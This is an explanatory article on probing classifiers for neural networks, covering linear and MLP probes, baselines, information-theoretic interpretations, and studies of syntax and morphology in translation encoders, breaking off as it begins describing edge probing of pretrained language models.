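# Probing neural networks: from syntax in translation encoders to world states in sequence models

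## What is a probe, and what does its score measure?

Probing is a method for studying what information a neural network's internal states contain. A researcher runs labelled examples through a trained network, keeping its weights fixed, and records the numbers it computes along the way. The researcher then trains a much smaller model, the probe, to predict the labels from those numbers alone. If the labels are parts of speech and the probe predicts them well on new sentences, the recorded numbers contain some information about part of speech, even if the network was never trained on such labels.

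Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, traces the method to studies of word vectors in 2015 and of a translation network in 2016. The name comes from Alain and Bengio's (2016) work on images, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, which compared their small classifiers to thermometers that measure temperature at many places at once. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, still count probes among the most widely used tools for analysing networks.

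### Networks, layers and activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers (a vector), forms weighted sums of them and usually passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. An activation, or hidden state, is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one input position, such as the fourth word of a sentence. It often has hundreds or thousands of entries, and a single entry seldom has an obvious meaning. Before the first layer, a language network looks up each word in a table of vectors, the input embeddings, so "love" starts with the same vector in every sentence.

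Many of these networks learn by predicting the next item in a sequence. The network receives the beginning of the sequence and assigns a probability to every possible next item, and training raises the probability of the item that came next. The items can be words, game moves or an agent's actions. A network trained this way on words is a language model.

A recurrent network reads its input one item at a time and combines each item with the hidden state from the previous step. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of the old state is kept at each step. A bidirectional LSTM runs one LSTM forwards over the input and another backwards, then joins their hidden states. Neural translation systems of the mid-2010s typically used an encoder-decoder, a pair of recurrent networks in which the encoder turns the source sentence into vectors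 and the decoder produces the translation from them word by word.

The transformer, the design behind current language models, handles all positions side by side. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their results to a running vector, the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the state after layer $\ell$ as

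$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the sum after the attention step. A probe on layer $\ell$ therefore reads the input embedding plus everything that the layers up to that point have added, whether or not any later layer makes use of it.

### The two models and their formulas

Belinkov uses separate notation for the network and the probe. The original model $f: x \mapsto \hat{y}$ is trained on an original dataset $\mathcal{D}_O = \{x^{(i)}, y^{(i)}\}$, and $f_l(x)$ denotes its activations at layer $l$. The probe $g: f_l(x) \mapsto \hat{z}$ maps those activations to a property $z$. It is trained on a probing dataset $\mathcal{D}_P = \{x^{(i)}, z^{(i)}\}$, and this training does not update $f$. In Belinkov's example, $f$ classifies texts by sentiment and $g$ predicts the words' parts of speech.

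The probe's score, $\mathrm{PERF}(g, f, \mathcal{D}_O, \mathcal{D}_P)$, depends on the probe, the network and two datasets. A figure such as "92% on part of speech" may change if any of the four changes.

A linear probe takes only weighted sums of the activations. With $h = f_l(x)$,

$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b).$$

The matrix $W$ has one row of weights per class, $b$ adds a constant per class, and the softmax turns the resulting scores into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total. With two classes the formula reduces to ordinary logistic regression:

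$$p(\text{noun} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise the cross-entropy, the average of $-\log p$ over the correct labels. Alain and Bengio point out that this problem is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local optimum. For a numerical property, such as a position on a map, the probe is a linear regression, with no softmax.

A nonlinear probe has at least one hidden layer of its own. The usual choice is the two-layer MLP, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write, with the constants left out, as

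$$p(z \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1 h)\big),$$

where ReLU replaces every negative number by zero. Such a probe can find patterns that no straight boundary captures. Suppose nouns sit at $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ and verbs at $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Any single line gets at least one of the four wrong. The score $|h_1 + h_2| - |h_1 - h_2|$ gets them all right, with $+2$ for the nouns and $-2$ for the verbs, and four ReLU units suffice to compute it. The price is capacity. For activations of 1,000 numbers and 45 part-of-speech tags, a linear probe has about 45,000 parameters, and an MLP with 1,000 hidden units has over a million.

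Researchers disagree about whether to prefer linear or multi-layer probes. Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018), in *What you can cram into a single vector*, built training sets of 100,000 sentences so that they could use multi-layer probes, in case the sentence vectors encoded a property nonlinearly. Others argue for weaker probes because they are less able to solve the task by themselves. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) adds a geometric argument for linear probes. If two language models give identical outputs for every input, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible affine map, $h' = Ah + c$. Any linear probe on $h$ therefore has an equivalent linear probe on $h'$ that gives exactly the same scores. A rule based on individual coordinates, such as "entry 17 is large", generally has no equivalent of the same kind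 on $h'$.

### A small example with invented numbers

The activations below are invented and have two entries each. Suppose a linear probe trained on six words learns $w = (2, -2)$ and $b = 0$. Its boundary is then the line $h_1 = h_2$, with nouns on one side and verbs on the other.

| Word | Label | Activation | $w \cdot h + b$ | $p(\text{noun})$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Training words* | | | | | |
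| child | noun | (2.0, 0.5) | 3 | 0.95 | noun |
| kitchen | noun | (3.0, 1.5) | 3 | 0.95 | noun |
| river | noun | (1.5, 1.0) | 1 | 0.73 | noun |
| eat | verb | (0.5, 2.0) | −3 | 0.05 | verb |
| sing | verb | (1.0, 2.5) | −3 | 0.05 | verb |
| bring | verb | (1.0, 1.5) | −1 | 0.27 | verb |
| *Held-out words* | | | | | |
| city | noun | (2.5, 1.0) | 3 | 0.95 | noun |
| window | noun | (2.0, 1.5) | 1 | 0.73 | noun |
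| idea | noun | (1.5, 2.0) | −1 | 0.27 | verb (wrong) |
| arrive | verb | (0.5, 1.0) | −1 | 0.27 | verb |

The probe classifies all six training words correctly, but this is weak evidence because its line was fitted to them. It classifies three of the four held-out words correctly, an accuracy of 75%. But three of those four words are nouns, so labeling every word "noun" without using the activations would also score 75%.

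### Baselines

Belinkov makes the same point with a made-up score of 87.8, which nobody can call high or low without a comparison. The simplest comparison is the majority-class score, which comes from always giving the most common answer. Other comparisons give the same kind of probe a less informative input. The probe can read the input embeddings, which shows how well it can do from the words alone, or the activations of an untrained network with the same architecture and random weights.

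Conneau and colleagues tested all of these on whole-sentence vectors, using MLP probes. Their tasks included the tense of the main verb, the number (singular or plural) of its subject, the sequence of top-level phrases in the sentence (20 classes), whether someone had swapped two neighbouring words, and which of 1,000 chosen words the sentence contained. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

| What the probe reads | Tense | Subject number | Top phrases | Swapped words | Word content |
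|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (majority class) | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 0.5 |
| Average of the input embeddings | 89.1 | 82.1 | 68.1 | 50.8 | 91.6 |
| Untrained bidirectional LSTM | 89.2 | 85.8 | 71.8 | 70.6 | 88.8 |
| English–French translation encoder | 89.5 | 90.3 | 81.9 | 73.7 | 58.3 |

The translation encoder's 89.5% on tense is well above the majority-class row but little improvement on the other two rows. Learning to translate added only 0.3 points to the accuracy with random weights. In 95.2% of the test sentences, the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in the sentence, so a probe can usually recover it from an average of word vectors. On top-level phrases, training raised accuracy by ten points over the untrained network, and we do need to explain that gain by what the encoder learned. On word content, training lowered accuracy by thirty points.

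The untrained LSTM in this experiment received good pretrained word vectors as input, which explains part of its strong performance. Random layers can also improve a probe's results. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after untrained layers, with the largest drop at the first ReLU.

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, examined why untrained networks do so well on single words. With all the labelled data, a probe on a random LSTM came within 3 points of their best language model on part of speech, and within 8 points on a harder set of 1,327 tags that describe how each word combines with its neighbours. When they cut the probe's training data to 1%, the probe on the random network did worse than simply giving each word its most frequent tag.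 They also found that random LSTMs preserve the identity of neighbouring words better than any of the trained networks. Their explanation is that a probe with plenty of data can memorise which word combinations go with which tags. Later authors devised control tasks and description-length measures to deal with this memorisation by the probe.

Larger models also gain little over the embedding baseline. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) compared BERT, a transformer language model from 2018, with vectors that depend only on the word itself. They estimated that BERT's vectors held more information about part of speech in only five of eleven languages, and concluded that most words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech. For grammatical relations, BERT's vectors held more information in every language, by at most 12%. Grammatical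 relations depend more on context. For example, "love" is the subject in "love is blind" and the object in "greed can blind love".

Label errors also affect what a high score means. Conneau and colleagues took their labels from an automatic parser, whose tense labels were 85% accurate in a hand check of 200 sentences. Scores near 89% therefore measure agreement with the parser, including its mistakes.

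A property is decodable if a given kind of probe predicts it from the activations better than a given baseline does, so calling it decodable means little without specifying both the kind of probe and the baseline.

### Computable, easily read, or used

Even a score well above its baselines can be interpreted in three ways: the property can be computed from the activations, the activations encode it in an easily read form, or the network uses it. Belinkov found that authors often wrote of the "quality", "readability" or "usability" of a representation without defining the terms, and so shifted from one interpretation to another.

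That a property is computable is the weakest of these claims, and information theory shows how weak. Let $S$ be the sentence, $R$ the activations and $T$ the property. The mutual information $I(T;R)$ is the number of bits by which knowledge of $R$ reduces uncertainty about $T$. Since the network computes $R$ from $S$, the data-processing inequality gives

$$I(T;R) \le I(T;S).$$

Processing can lose information about $T$ but cannot add any. Pimentel and colleagues argue further that if no two sentences produce the same activations, which is almost certain when the vectors are real-valued, then the sentence could in principle be recovered from the activations. BERT's activations would then contain exactly as much information about part of speech as the raw text does, and so would those of any untrained network that keeps its inputs distinct. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) compares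 this to a problem neuroscientists call "decoding from the retina". A good enough decoder can identify objects from the retina's signals, but this does not show that the retina recognises objects.

This view of probing has a consequence for the choice of probe. A probe $q$ with cross-entropy $H_q(T \mid R)$ yields a lower bound,

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R),$$

where $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations. In the invented example, if the four held-out words stood for the whole language, $H(T)$ would be 0.81 bits and the cross-entropy 0.72, so the activations would hold at least 0.09 bits about word class. A better probe tightens the bound, and Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the strongest probe available. Hewitt and Liang had asked whether a high score means that the representation encodes linguistic structure or that the probe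 has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. As a statement about quantity of information they are right, but a quantity that comes out the same for a trained layer and for plain text cannot show what training achieved.

Most experimenters want to know whether the property is easy to read. Alain and Bengio illustrate the difference with a photograph of a lion and a printout of an image file in hexadecimal code. The printout holds at least as much information, but a person can recognize a lion only in the photograph. They measured a similar difference inside ResNet-50, an image classifier. The error of a linear probe fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they probed, even though later layers cannot hold more information about the image than the input does.

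Pimentel and colleagues stress, however, that ease of extraction needs a definition. Using a linear probe defines a property as easy to extract if weighted sums can read it. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) instead measures information from the standpoint of an agent that has to learn from a limited set of examples. For such an agent, the data-processing inequality fails, so processing a sentence can make it more informative. Under either definition, a low score does not prove that a property is absent, because it may be present in a form that this probe cannot extract with this much data.

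Neither reading so far covers whether the network uses the information. Information counts as used when changing or removing it inside the network changes the output in the expected way. A probe's score cannot establish this because, as Belinkov observes, the probe is trained separately from the network and its score doesn't measure the network's performance on its own task. Suppose the next layer of the network in the invented example computes only the sum $h_1 + h_2$. The activations for "child" and "eat" both sum to 2.5, so the rest of the network treats the two words identically, while the probe, which uses the difference $h_1 - h_2$, tells them apart with 95% confidence. Only an intervention, a deliberate change to the activations while the network runs, would show that the network doesn't use this difference.

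## What did logistic regression find in translation encoders?

No single paper invented probing. Several groups arrived at it in 2015 and 2016, under different names and with different kinds of vector.

### The first probing papers

The earliest of these papers, Köhn's *What's in an Embedding?* (2015), studied word embeddings. Köhn objected that researchers had judged embeddings on a narrow set of word-similarity tasks and almost only in English. He instead compared them in several languages by how well a linear classifier could predict syntactic features from them. According to a replication, notebook.community's *Köhn*, most embedding methods scored about the same, but embeddings built from grammatical dependencies did better, particularly when the vectors were short.

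Gupta, Boleda and colleagues (2015), in *Distributional vectors encode referential attributes*, looked for facts rather than grammar in word vectors. These vectors were known to capture loose similarities, such as that Italy is more like Spain than like Germany. Gupta and colleagues found that an ordinary regression model could also recover, with reasonable accuracy, facts of the more specific kind held in databases, such as that Italy has 60 million inhabitants.

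In *Probing for semantic evidence of composition by means of simple classification tasks*, Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik (2016) proposed testing whole-sentence vectors on specially built sets of sentences. Each classification task would target one kind of information that a vector for a sentence's meaning ought to hold.

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested for more basic properties, namely sentence length, word content and word order. They compared averaged word vectors with sentence vectors from an auto-encoder, an encoder-decoder that learns to reproduce its input, so the encoder's final state has to carry the whole sentence. A two-layer MLP probe predicted which of eight length bands a sentence fell into. Its accuracy was 82% to 87% on the auto-encoder's vectors, once they were large enough, and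 45% to 65% on the averages. Always choosing the most common band would score 20.1%.

An average has no obvious place to store a word count. Adi and colleagues replaced every word with a random one and the score barely fell, so telltale words were not the main explanation. They found a better one in the size of the vector. Suppose that the entries of the word vectors scatter around zero with variance $\sigma^2$ and that the words are independent. The average $\bar{w}$ of $n$ such vectors in $d$ dimensions then has an expected squared length of

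$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \bar{w} \rVert^2 = \frac{d\,\sigma^2}{n},$$

so a five-word sentence has about four times the squared length of a twenty-word one.

Adi and colleagues also ran a control for word order. Given two words and the averaged vector, the probe picked the earlier word 70% of the time, although an average is the same whatever the order. When they withheld the sentence vector and trained the probe on the two words alone, accuracy fell by only about 3 points, because some English words tend to come before others and the probe had learned which. The same removal caused a large drop for the auto-encoder, whose largest vectors had reached 91%, so its vectors did carry the word order of the particular sentence.

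Alain and Bengio published their work on image networks two months later. Their probes predicted the classes the network was trained to predict. In ResNet-50, the probe's error fell at fifteen of the sixteen steps from the input to the last probed layer, although training directly pushes only the final layer to make the classes linearly separable. They also built a 128-layer network for handwritten digits, far deeper than the task needed, and added a connection that bypassed the first half. The network trained successfully, but the probes found no useful signal in the bypassed half, a fault that the training loss did not reveal.

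### Voice, tense and phrases in a translation encoder

In *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, Shi, Padhi and Knight (2016) used logistic regression to test whether the encoders in neural translation systems picked up syntax as a by-product of learning to translate. The question arose because neural systems learned from strings of words alone, yet could match or surpass older systems that also used parse trees.

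In their first experiment, they trained an English–French system on 110 million words of English text with its French translation, then ran 10,000 other English sentences through the encoder and labelled each one active or passive. For each sentence, they kept the LSTM's cell state (the memory that its gates update) after the last word, a vector of 1,000 numbers. A logistic regression trained on 9,000 of these vectors classified 92.8% of the other 1,000 correctly. Always answering "active" scores 82.8%. The probe made 72 mistakes, compared with 172 for the constant answer, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The same kind of probe scored 82.7% on vectors from an English auto-encoder.

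The main experiments compared five two-layer LSTM encoder-decoders with 1,000 units per layer. Two translated English, one into French and the other into German. Another two were auto-encoders, one for normal English sentences and one for sentences with their words scrambled. Shi and colleagues treated the auto-encoders as a lower bound, since copying words need not involve any syntax. The fifth model learned to turn an English sentence into its parse tree, and its encoder served as an upper bound. None of the models had attention, which would have let the decoder look back at individual source words, because Shi and colleagues wanted the final vector to summarise the whole sentence.

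Shi and colleagues probed each of the encoder's two layers separately for five labels. Three describe the whole sentence: its voice, its tense, and the sequence of phrases at the top of its syntax tree, such as a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The probe predicted these from the cell state after the last word. The other two labels are a word's part of speech and the type of the smallest phrase that contains it, which the probe predicted from the cell state just after that word.

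They also tried to find out how many units a probe needs. They trained the logistic regression on all 1,000 units, removed those with the smallest weights, and repeated this until ten were left.

| Label | Describes | Classes | Layer with higher accuracy in translation encoders | Ten units almost as good as 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | sentence | 2 | upper | yes |
| Tense | sentence | 2 | upper (clearest case) | yes |
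| Top-level phrases | sentence | 20 | upper | no |
| Part of speech | word | 45 | lower | no |
| Smallest phrase | word | 24 | lower | no |

The translation encoders and the parser reached about 95% accuracy on voice and tense, while both auto-encoders scored near the majority-class baseline. Every model beat that baseline on the other three labels, but the translation encoders were far ahead of the auto-encoders. The choice of French or German as the target language made little difference. Shi and colleagues concluded that the lower layer keeps local features of words and the upper layer stores more global information.

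Ten units are enough to predict voice, but the other 990 may also encode it. If two units carry the same signal, the pruning procedure can drop one of them without losing accuracy. The comparison between models is more informative. In the parser's lower layer, ten units came much closer to the full accuracy on part of speech than they did in the translation encoders, so this information seems to be concentrated in a few units in the parser and spread across more units in the translation encoders.

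Shi and colleagues did not test an average of word vectors or an untrained encoder. Conneau and colleagues later tested both on the tense of the main verb, and each scored within half a point of a translation encoder. They used different data and probes, but their result suggests that the gap Shi and colleagues found between translation encoders and auto-encoders on tense may be due as much to auto-encoding making tense harder to detect as to translation training adding information about it.

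### Whole trees from a retrained decoder

Logistic regression could choose one label out of twenty but couldn't produce a whole parse tree, so Shi and colleagues replaced it with a much larger model, a new decoder that started with random weights. They attached it to each trained encoder, kept the encoder fixed, and trained the decoder to write out the sentence's tree as a string of brackets and phrase labels. They trained it on about 8.2 million sentences, nearly all with trees from an automatic parser, and tested it on 2,416 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with hand-made trees.

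The usual score for a predicted tree is F1. If $P$ is the share of predicted phrases that appear in the correct tree and $R$ is the share of correct phrases that the prediction contains, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The table also gives the average edit distance, which is the number of nodes one must insert, delete or rename to turn the predicted tree into the correct one. The BLEU column gives each model's score on its original task. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short word sequences an output shares with a reference text.

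| What the encoder first learned to produce | BLEU | Tree F1 | Usable trees (of 2,416) | Edit distance | F1 on 569 shared sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 24.59 | 79.27 | 1,093 | 17.77 | 86.62 |
| German | 12.60 | 80.34 | 974 | 17.11 | 85.36 |
| The same English sentence | 89.11 | 59.35 | 796 | 31.25 | 70.91 |
| The same scrambled sentence | 88.84 | 46.64 | 818 | 34.43 | 58.67 |
| Parse trees | – | 89.61 | 2,362 | 11.50 | 93.76 |

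The F1 scores overstate the performance of every encoder except the parser's. The scoring software accepts a tree only if it has as many leaves as the sentence has words, and more than half of the trees from the translation encoders failed this test. Each score therefore covers a different set of sentences, probably the easier ones for that model. As a check, Shi and colleagues also measured edit distance, which covers nearly all of the sentences and ranks the five encoders in the same order. They also rescored the models on the 569 sentences for which all five produced usable trees. These sentences are short, averaging 12.5 words against 23.5 in the full test set. On them, the French encoder's lead over the English auto-encoder shrinks from 20 points to 16.

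The remaining errors were mostly in fine detail. The decoder on a translation encoder made roughly twice as many errors of most types as the directly trained parser. But it made more than sixteen times as many errors in which the main word of a phrase gets the wrong part of speech and the phrase then ends up in the wrong place. In one example, the decoder tagged "beyond" as an adverb instead of a preposition, and the prepositional phrase went missing. Even on the shared short sentences, about 13 to 15% of the part-of-speech tags were wrong.

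Shi and colleagues cautioned that the retrained decoder is highly nonlinear, which in itself raises the scores. Trained on eight million trees, it can learn a good deal of English grammar on its own, so an F1 of 79 does not show that the encoder computed 79% of a parse. The scores are useful only for comparing encoders. Every row used the same decoder and training data, so the differences between rows must come from the encoders.

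### The auto-encoder puzzle

Logistic regression on the auto-encoder's states predicted voice no better than answering "active" every time, which is odd given the auto-encoder's BLEU score. The decoder receives only the encoder's states, and from these it reproduces test sentences at 89.11 BLEU. A reader could tell from such a copy whether the sentence was passive. Voice can therefore be recovered from the states by running the decoder, parsing its output, and applying the rule that produced the original labels. Shi and colleagues mention the option of decoding the sentence and parsing it.

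Adi and colleagues found signs that the decoder in their auto-encoders filled in much of the sentence from patterns it had learned from English. When they raised the vector size from 750 to 1,000, the probe's accuracy on word content fell while BLEU kept rising. When they shuffled the words of the test sentences, the probe's scores on the encoder hardly changed, but BLEU fell from 32.5 to 8.2. This doesn't explain the results from Shi and colleagues' models, however. Their scrambled auto-encoder copied word lists with no grammatical order at 88.84 BLEU, almost as well as the ordinary auto-encoder copied normal sentences. The scrambled model's encoder must have passed on which words occurred and where.

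Shi and colleagues wrote in their introductory example that voice is no longer easy to access, but later wrote that the auto-encoders do not learn to record it. Only the first description fits the BLEU scores. In information theory terms, the states contain the voice of nearly every sentence, but it cannot be recovered with weighted sums.

An invented case shows how a vector can hold a sentence's words exactly and still hide its voice from a linear probe. Suppose that an encoder has a separate entry for every combination of word type and position, and that a sentence is passive when a participle directly follows a form of "be". Consider only those two word types in four sentences:

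| Sentence | Position of "be" | Position of participle | Voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was seen. | 2 | 3 | passive |
| The plan for Friday was dropped. | 5 | 6 | passive |
| She was late and had missed it. | 2 | 6 | active |
| The plan chosen first was bold. | 5 | 3 | active |

Let $B_i$ be the probe's weight for "be" in position $i$, $P_j$ its weight for a participle in position $j$, and $b$ its constant. To get all four sentences right, the probe needs

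$$B_2 + P_3 + b > 0, \qquad B_5 + P_6 + b > 0,$$

$$B_2 + P_6 + b < 0, \qquad B_5 + P_3 + b < 0.$$

Adding the first two conditions gives $B_2 + B_5 + P_3 + P_6 + 2b > 0$, but adding the last two shows that the same sum is less than zero, so no weights can satisfy both. This contradiction does not arise for a decoder that only has to output the right word at each position, or for an MLP probe with enough hidden units.

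Nobody has shown that Shi and colleagues' auto-encoder stores sentences in this way. Training on translation plausibly favors combining the two words into one signal more than training on copying does, because the French decoder must produce a verb form that depends on both words, while a copying decoder only has to reproduce each word.

### Parts of speech and word forms in other languages

English words change little in form, so an English encoder is poorly suited to studying morphology, or how prefixes and endings build up words. In *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017) probed systems they had trained to translate from Arabic, German, French and Czech, using transcripts of TED talks. The systems were two-layer LSTMs with 500 units per layer, this time with attention. The probe was a two-layer MLP; a linear probe showed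 similar trends but scored lower. The probe predicted each word's part of speech and, for some languages, a full morphological tag that also records features such as number and gender. The Arabic data had 1,969 such tags.

The form of the input mattered most. A word-based encoder starts from one learned vector per word, whereas a character-based encoder computes each word's vector from its spelling. In the Arabic–English system, switching from words to characters raised part-of-speech accuracy from 89.6% to 95.4% and BLEU from 24.7 to 28.4. In the Arabic–Hebrew system, accuracy rose by 14.3 points overall and by 37.6 points on words that had not occurred in training. Arabic marks the definite article with the prefix "Al-" and many plurals with regular endings. A character-based encoder can learn these patterns and apply them to new words.

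Accuracy differed less between layers. For German, it rose from 91.1% at the word vectors to 93.6% at the first layer and was 93.5% at the second. For French, it was 92.1%, 95.1% and 94.6%. Adding a second layer still improved translation, by 1.1 BLEU for Arabic–Hebrew. Belinkov and colleagues guessed that the lower layer represents more about the structure of words and the upper layer more about their meaning.

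Belinkov and colleagues trained systems on the same Arabic sentences with English, German or Hebrew translations. English gave the best tags and Hebrew, whose morphology is the most like that of Arabic, gave the worst. This was surprising, because translating into a language with rich morphology might be expected to make the encoder learn more about the morphology of the source. English is also the easiest of the three to translate into, so they suspected that a better translator simply learns better vectors. That explanation has limits, because an auto-encoder copied its input almost perfectly and still gave worse tags than any of the translation systems. With German as the source, accuracy was 93.5% when the target was English, 92.7% when it was Arabic and 89.3% when it was German again. The auto-encoder's weakness thus persists with a nonlinear probe, though here it is a gap of about four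 points rather than a complete failure.

Belinkov and colleagues later withdrew one conclusion of this paper. In the conference version, they reported that Arabic part-of-speech accuracy was 89.6% in an encoder that reads Arabic but only 43.9% in a decoder that writes it, and concluded that attention removes the decoder's need to learn about words. Their corrected version puts the decoder at 86.7%. It lists 43.9% as the accuracy for predicting the part of speech of the *next* word, and the old scores for four other language pairs reappear in the same way. The original experiment had evidently matched each activation with a label one position too late, which hid how much information the decoder's activations contained about the current word.

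The baselines in this early work were also weak. In *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2017) noted that both Shi and colleagues and the morphology paper had compared their part-of-speech scores with a baseline that gives every word the same tag. A fairer baseline, which gives each word its own most frequent tag, scores 91.95% for English.

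They then trained four-layer LSTMs to translate English into five languages and added a second task, semantic tagging, which uses 66 tags for distinctions of meaning that part-of-speech tags don't capture. In "Sarah bought herself a book", "herself" is reflexive, while in "Sarah herself bought a book" it adds emphasis. A per-word baseline cannot distinguish these two uses. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the English–French encoder and for an auto-encoder whose copies scored 96.6 BLEU.

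| What the probe reads | Part of speech, French | Part of speech, auto-encoder | Semantic tag, French | Semantic tag, auto-encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent tag per word (no activations) | 91.95 | 91.95 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Word vectors | 87.9 | 87.4 | 81.8 | 81.2 |
| Layer 1 | 92.1 | 89.4 | 87.8 | 84.5 |
| Layer 2 | 91.8 | 88.3 | 87.4 | 83.2 |
| Layer 3 | 92.1 | 87.9 | 87.9 | 82.9 |
| Layer 4 | 92.5 | 86.9 | 88.4 | 82.1 |

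The translation encoder scores 92% on part of speech, barely better than looking up each word's usual tag, so this is little evidence that the encoder learned syntax. On semantic tags, it beats the same kind of baseline by about six points, and that gain requires context. The fourth layer is the best for semantic tags with every target language except Chinese. This modestly supports the earlier guess about meaning in upper layers. (Later work on language models tested this kind of layering in much more detail.) In the auto-encoder, accuracy on both tasks falls steadily after the first layer.

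The effect of the target language largely disappeared when the training set had 2 million sentences. Scores for the foreign target languages differed by about half a point, apart from slightly lower scores for Chinese. When the researchers cut the training data to 200,000 sentences, close to the amount in the morphology paper, differences of one to two points returned. Small training sets may therefore explain much of the earlier ranking.

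### Constituent labels across six target languages

Part of speech depends mainly on the word and its close neighbours, but the target language could still affect how an encoder represents larger structures. Chang and Rafferty (2020), in *Encodings of Source Syntax*, tested this with labels from higher in the parse tree. In "The dog chased the cat", the word "cat" is a noun, its parent in the tree is a noun phrase, its grandparent a verb phrase and its great-grandparent the sentence. They trained four-layer LSTM encoders with attention on about 11 million English sentences from United Nations documents, with Spanish, French, Russian, Arabic, Chinese or English itself as the target. An MLP probe read the top layer after each word and predicted one of the four labels. They trained 20 probes for each combination of target and label to average out the effects of random initial weights. Their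 baseline predicted each word's most frequent label.

All five translation encoders beat this baseline on parents, grandparents and great-grandparents, by the widest margin on great-grandparents. The auto-encoder did not beat it consistently. Every encoder scored slightly below the baseline on part of speech, consistent with the results of Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues.

The encoders for the five foreign target languages differed by less than 2% in their scores on each of the three higher labels. They also did well and badly on the same labels, with scores on individual grandparent and great-grandparent labels correlating above 0.99 between any two targets. The scores were this similar even though translation quality ranged from 24.9 BLEU for Chinese to 56.3 for Spanish. This suggests that an English encoder learns much the same syntax for any target language other than English.

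Chang and Rafferty then read the 50 sentences with the highest great-grandparent accuracy and the 50 with the lowest. In the worst group, 16 sentences either left out words that would have signalled the structure, as in "He pronounced the homework finished", where "was" is missing, or used one noun phrase to rename another, as in "Grant, the star baker". None of the best 50 did either of these things. The best group had many more infinitives (26 sentences against 5) and negations (13 against 4), both of which English marks with a separate word. Chang and Rafferty concluded that the encoders rely on explicit cues. However, the worst sentences were also more than twice as long on average (21.7 words against 9.3), which confounds the comparison.

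Some of the failures occurred because these encoders read from left to right and the probe used only the state after the current word. In "[sentence], said Alex", the opening words can't be identified as part of an embedded sentence until the encoder reads "said". Ten such sentences were in the worst group and none were in the best.

To separate the effect of translation from that of the LSTM design, Chang and Rafferty trained LSTMs of the same size directly on the constituent labels. These did worse than the probes on translation encoders for all three higher labels, but they were trained on only about 160,000 labelled words, whereas the translation encoders had already been trained on millions of sentences. Still, the two kinds of model tended to fail on the same sentences, with a correlation of 0.84.

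A parser based on an explicit grammar had 7 to 9% lower accuracy overall, but it did 9% better than the translation encoders on the 50 sentences that were hardest for them. Part of this reversal is a selection effect, because almost any model with different weaknesses will look good on sentences chosen for another model's failures. The directly trained LSTMs help to gauge this effect, because Chang and Rafferty had not used them to choose the sentences either. The grammar-based parser still beat them by 6%, so the two LSTM-based models share a real weakness on such sentences, probably because of their architecture or because they read in one direction.

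Chang and Rafferty suggested that networks with access to later words might depend less on explicit cues. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, had already compared a bidirectional LSTM encoder with a transformer encoder without training a probe. For each occurrence of a word, they found the ten other occurrences with the most similar hidden states. For English words in the transformer, 67% of these neighbours were close relatives in WordNet, a database of synonyms and other word relations, against 24% in the LSTM. The transformer was not clearly better at grouping words with similar syntactic structure around them. Their method avoids the question of what a probe learns by itself, but it detects only properties that dominate the distances between vectors. A property such as voice, which ten units out of a thousand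 can carry, could easily have no effect on the list of neighbours.

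## Which layers of language models carry parts of speech and syntactic relations?

From 2018, researchers turned from translation encoders to pretrained language models. A developer trains such a network once, on a large amount of unlabelled text, and other people use its activations as input to their own systems. Using these activations improved results on parsing and many other language tasks, and researchers wanted to know what they contained that ordinary word vectors lacked.

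ELMo combines two LSTM language models, one predicting the next word and the other the previous word. GPT, OpenAI's first transformer language model, has 12 layers and predicts each word from the words to its left. BERT was trained mainly to fill in hidden words from the context on both sides. It has a 12-layer version, BERT-base, and a 24-layer version, BERT-large.

### Edge probing

Earlier probing papers each used their own labels, classifier and score, which made it hard to compare how well a model encoded grammar and meaning. *What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced edge probing, a single probe design for many tasks. It treats an annotated sentence as a graph, with labelled lines, or edges, connecting words or phrases, and the probe predicts each edge's label separately.

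Take a sentence containing "eat strawberry ice cream". One edge links "eat" to "strawberry ice cream" and labels the phrase as the thing eaten. The experimenter runs the whole sentence through the frozen network, but passes the probe only the vectors from these two spans of text. The probe first shortens each vector $e_i$ with a learned matrix $A$, to 256 numbers in the version that *Trained on 100 million words and still in shape* (2023) describes. It then combines the vectors in each span $s$ into one:

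$$r_s = \sum_{i \in s} a_i\, A e_i, \qquad \sum_{i \in s} a_i = 1.$$

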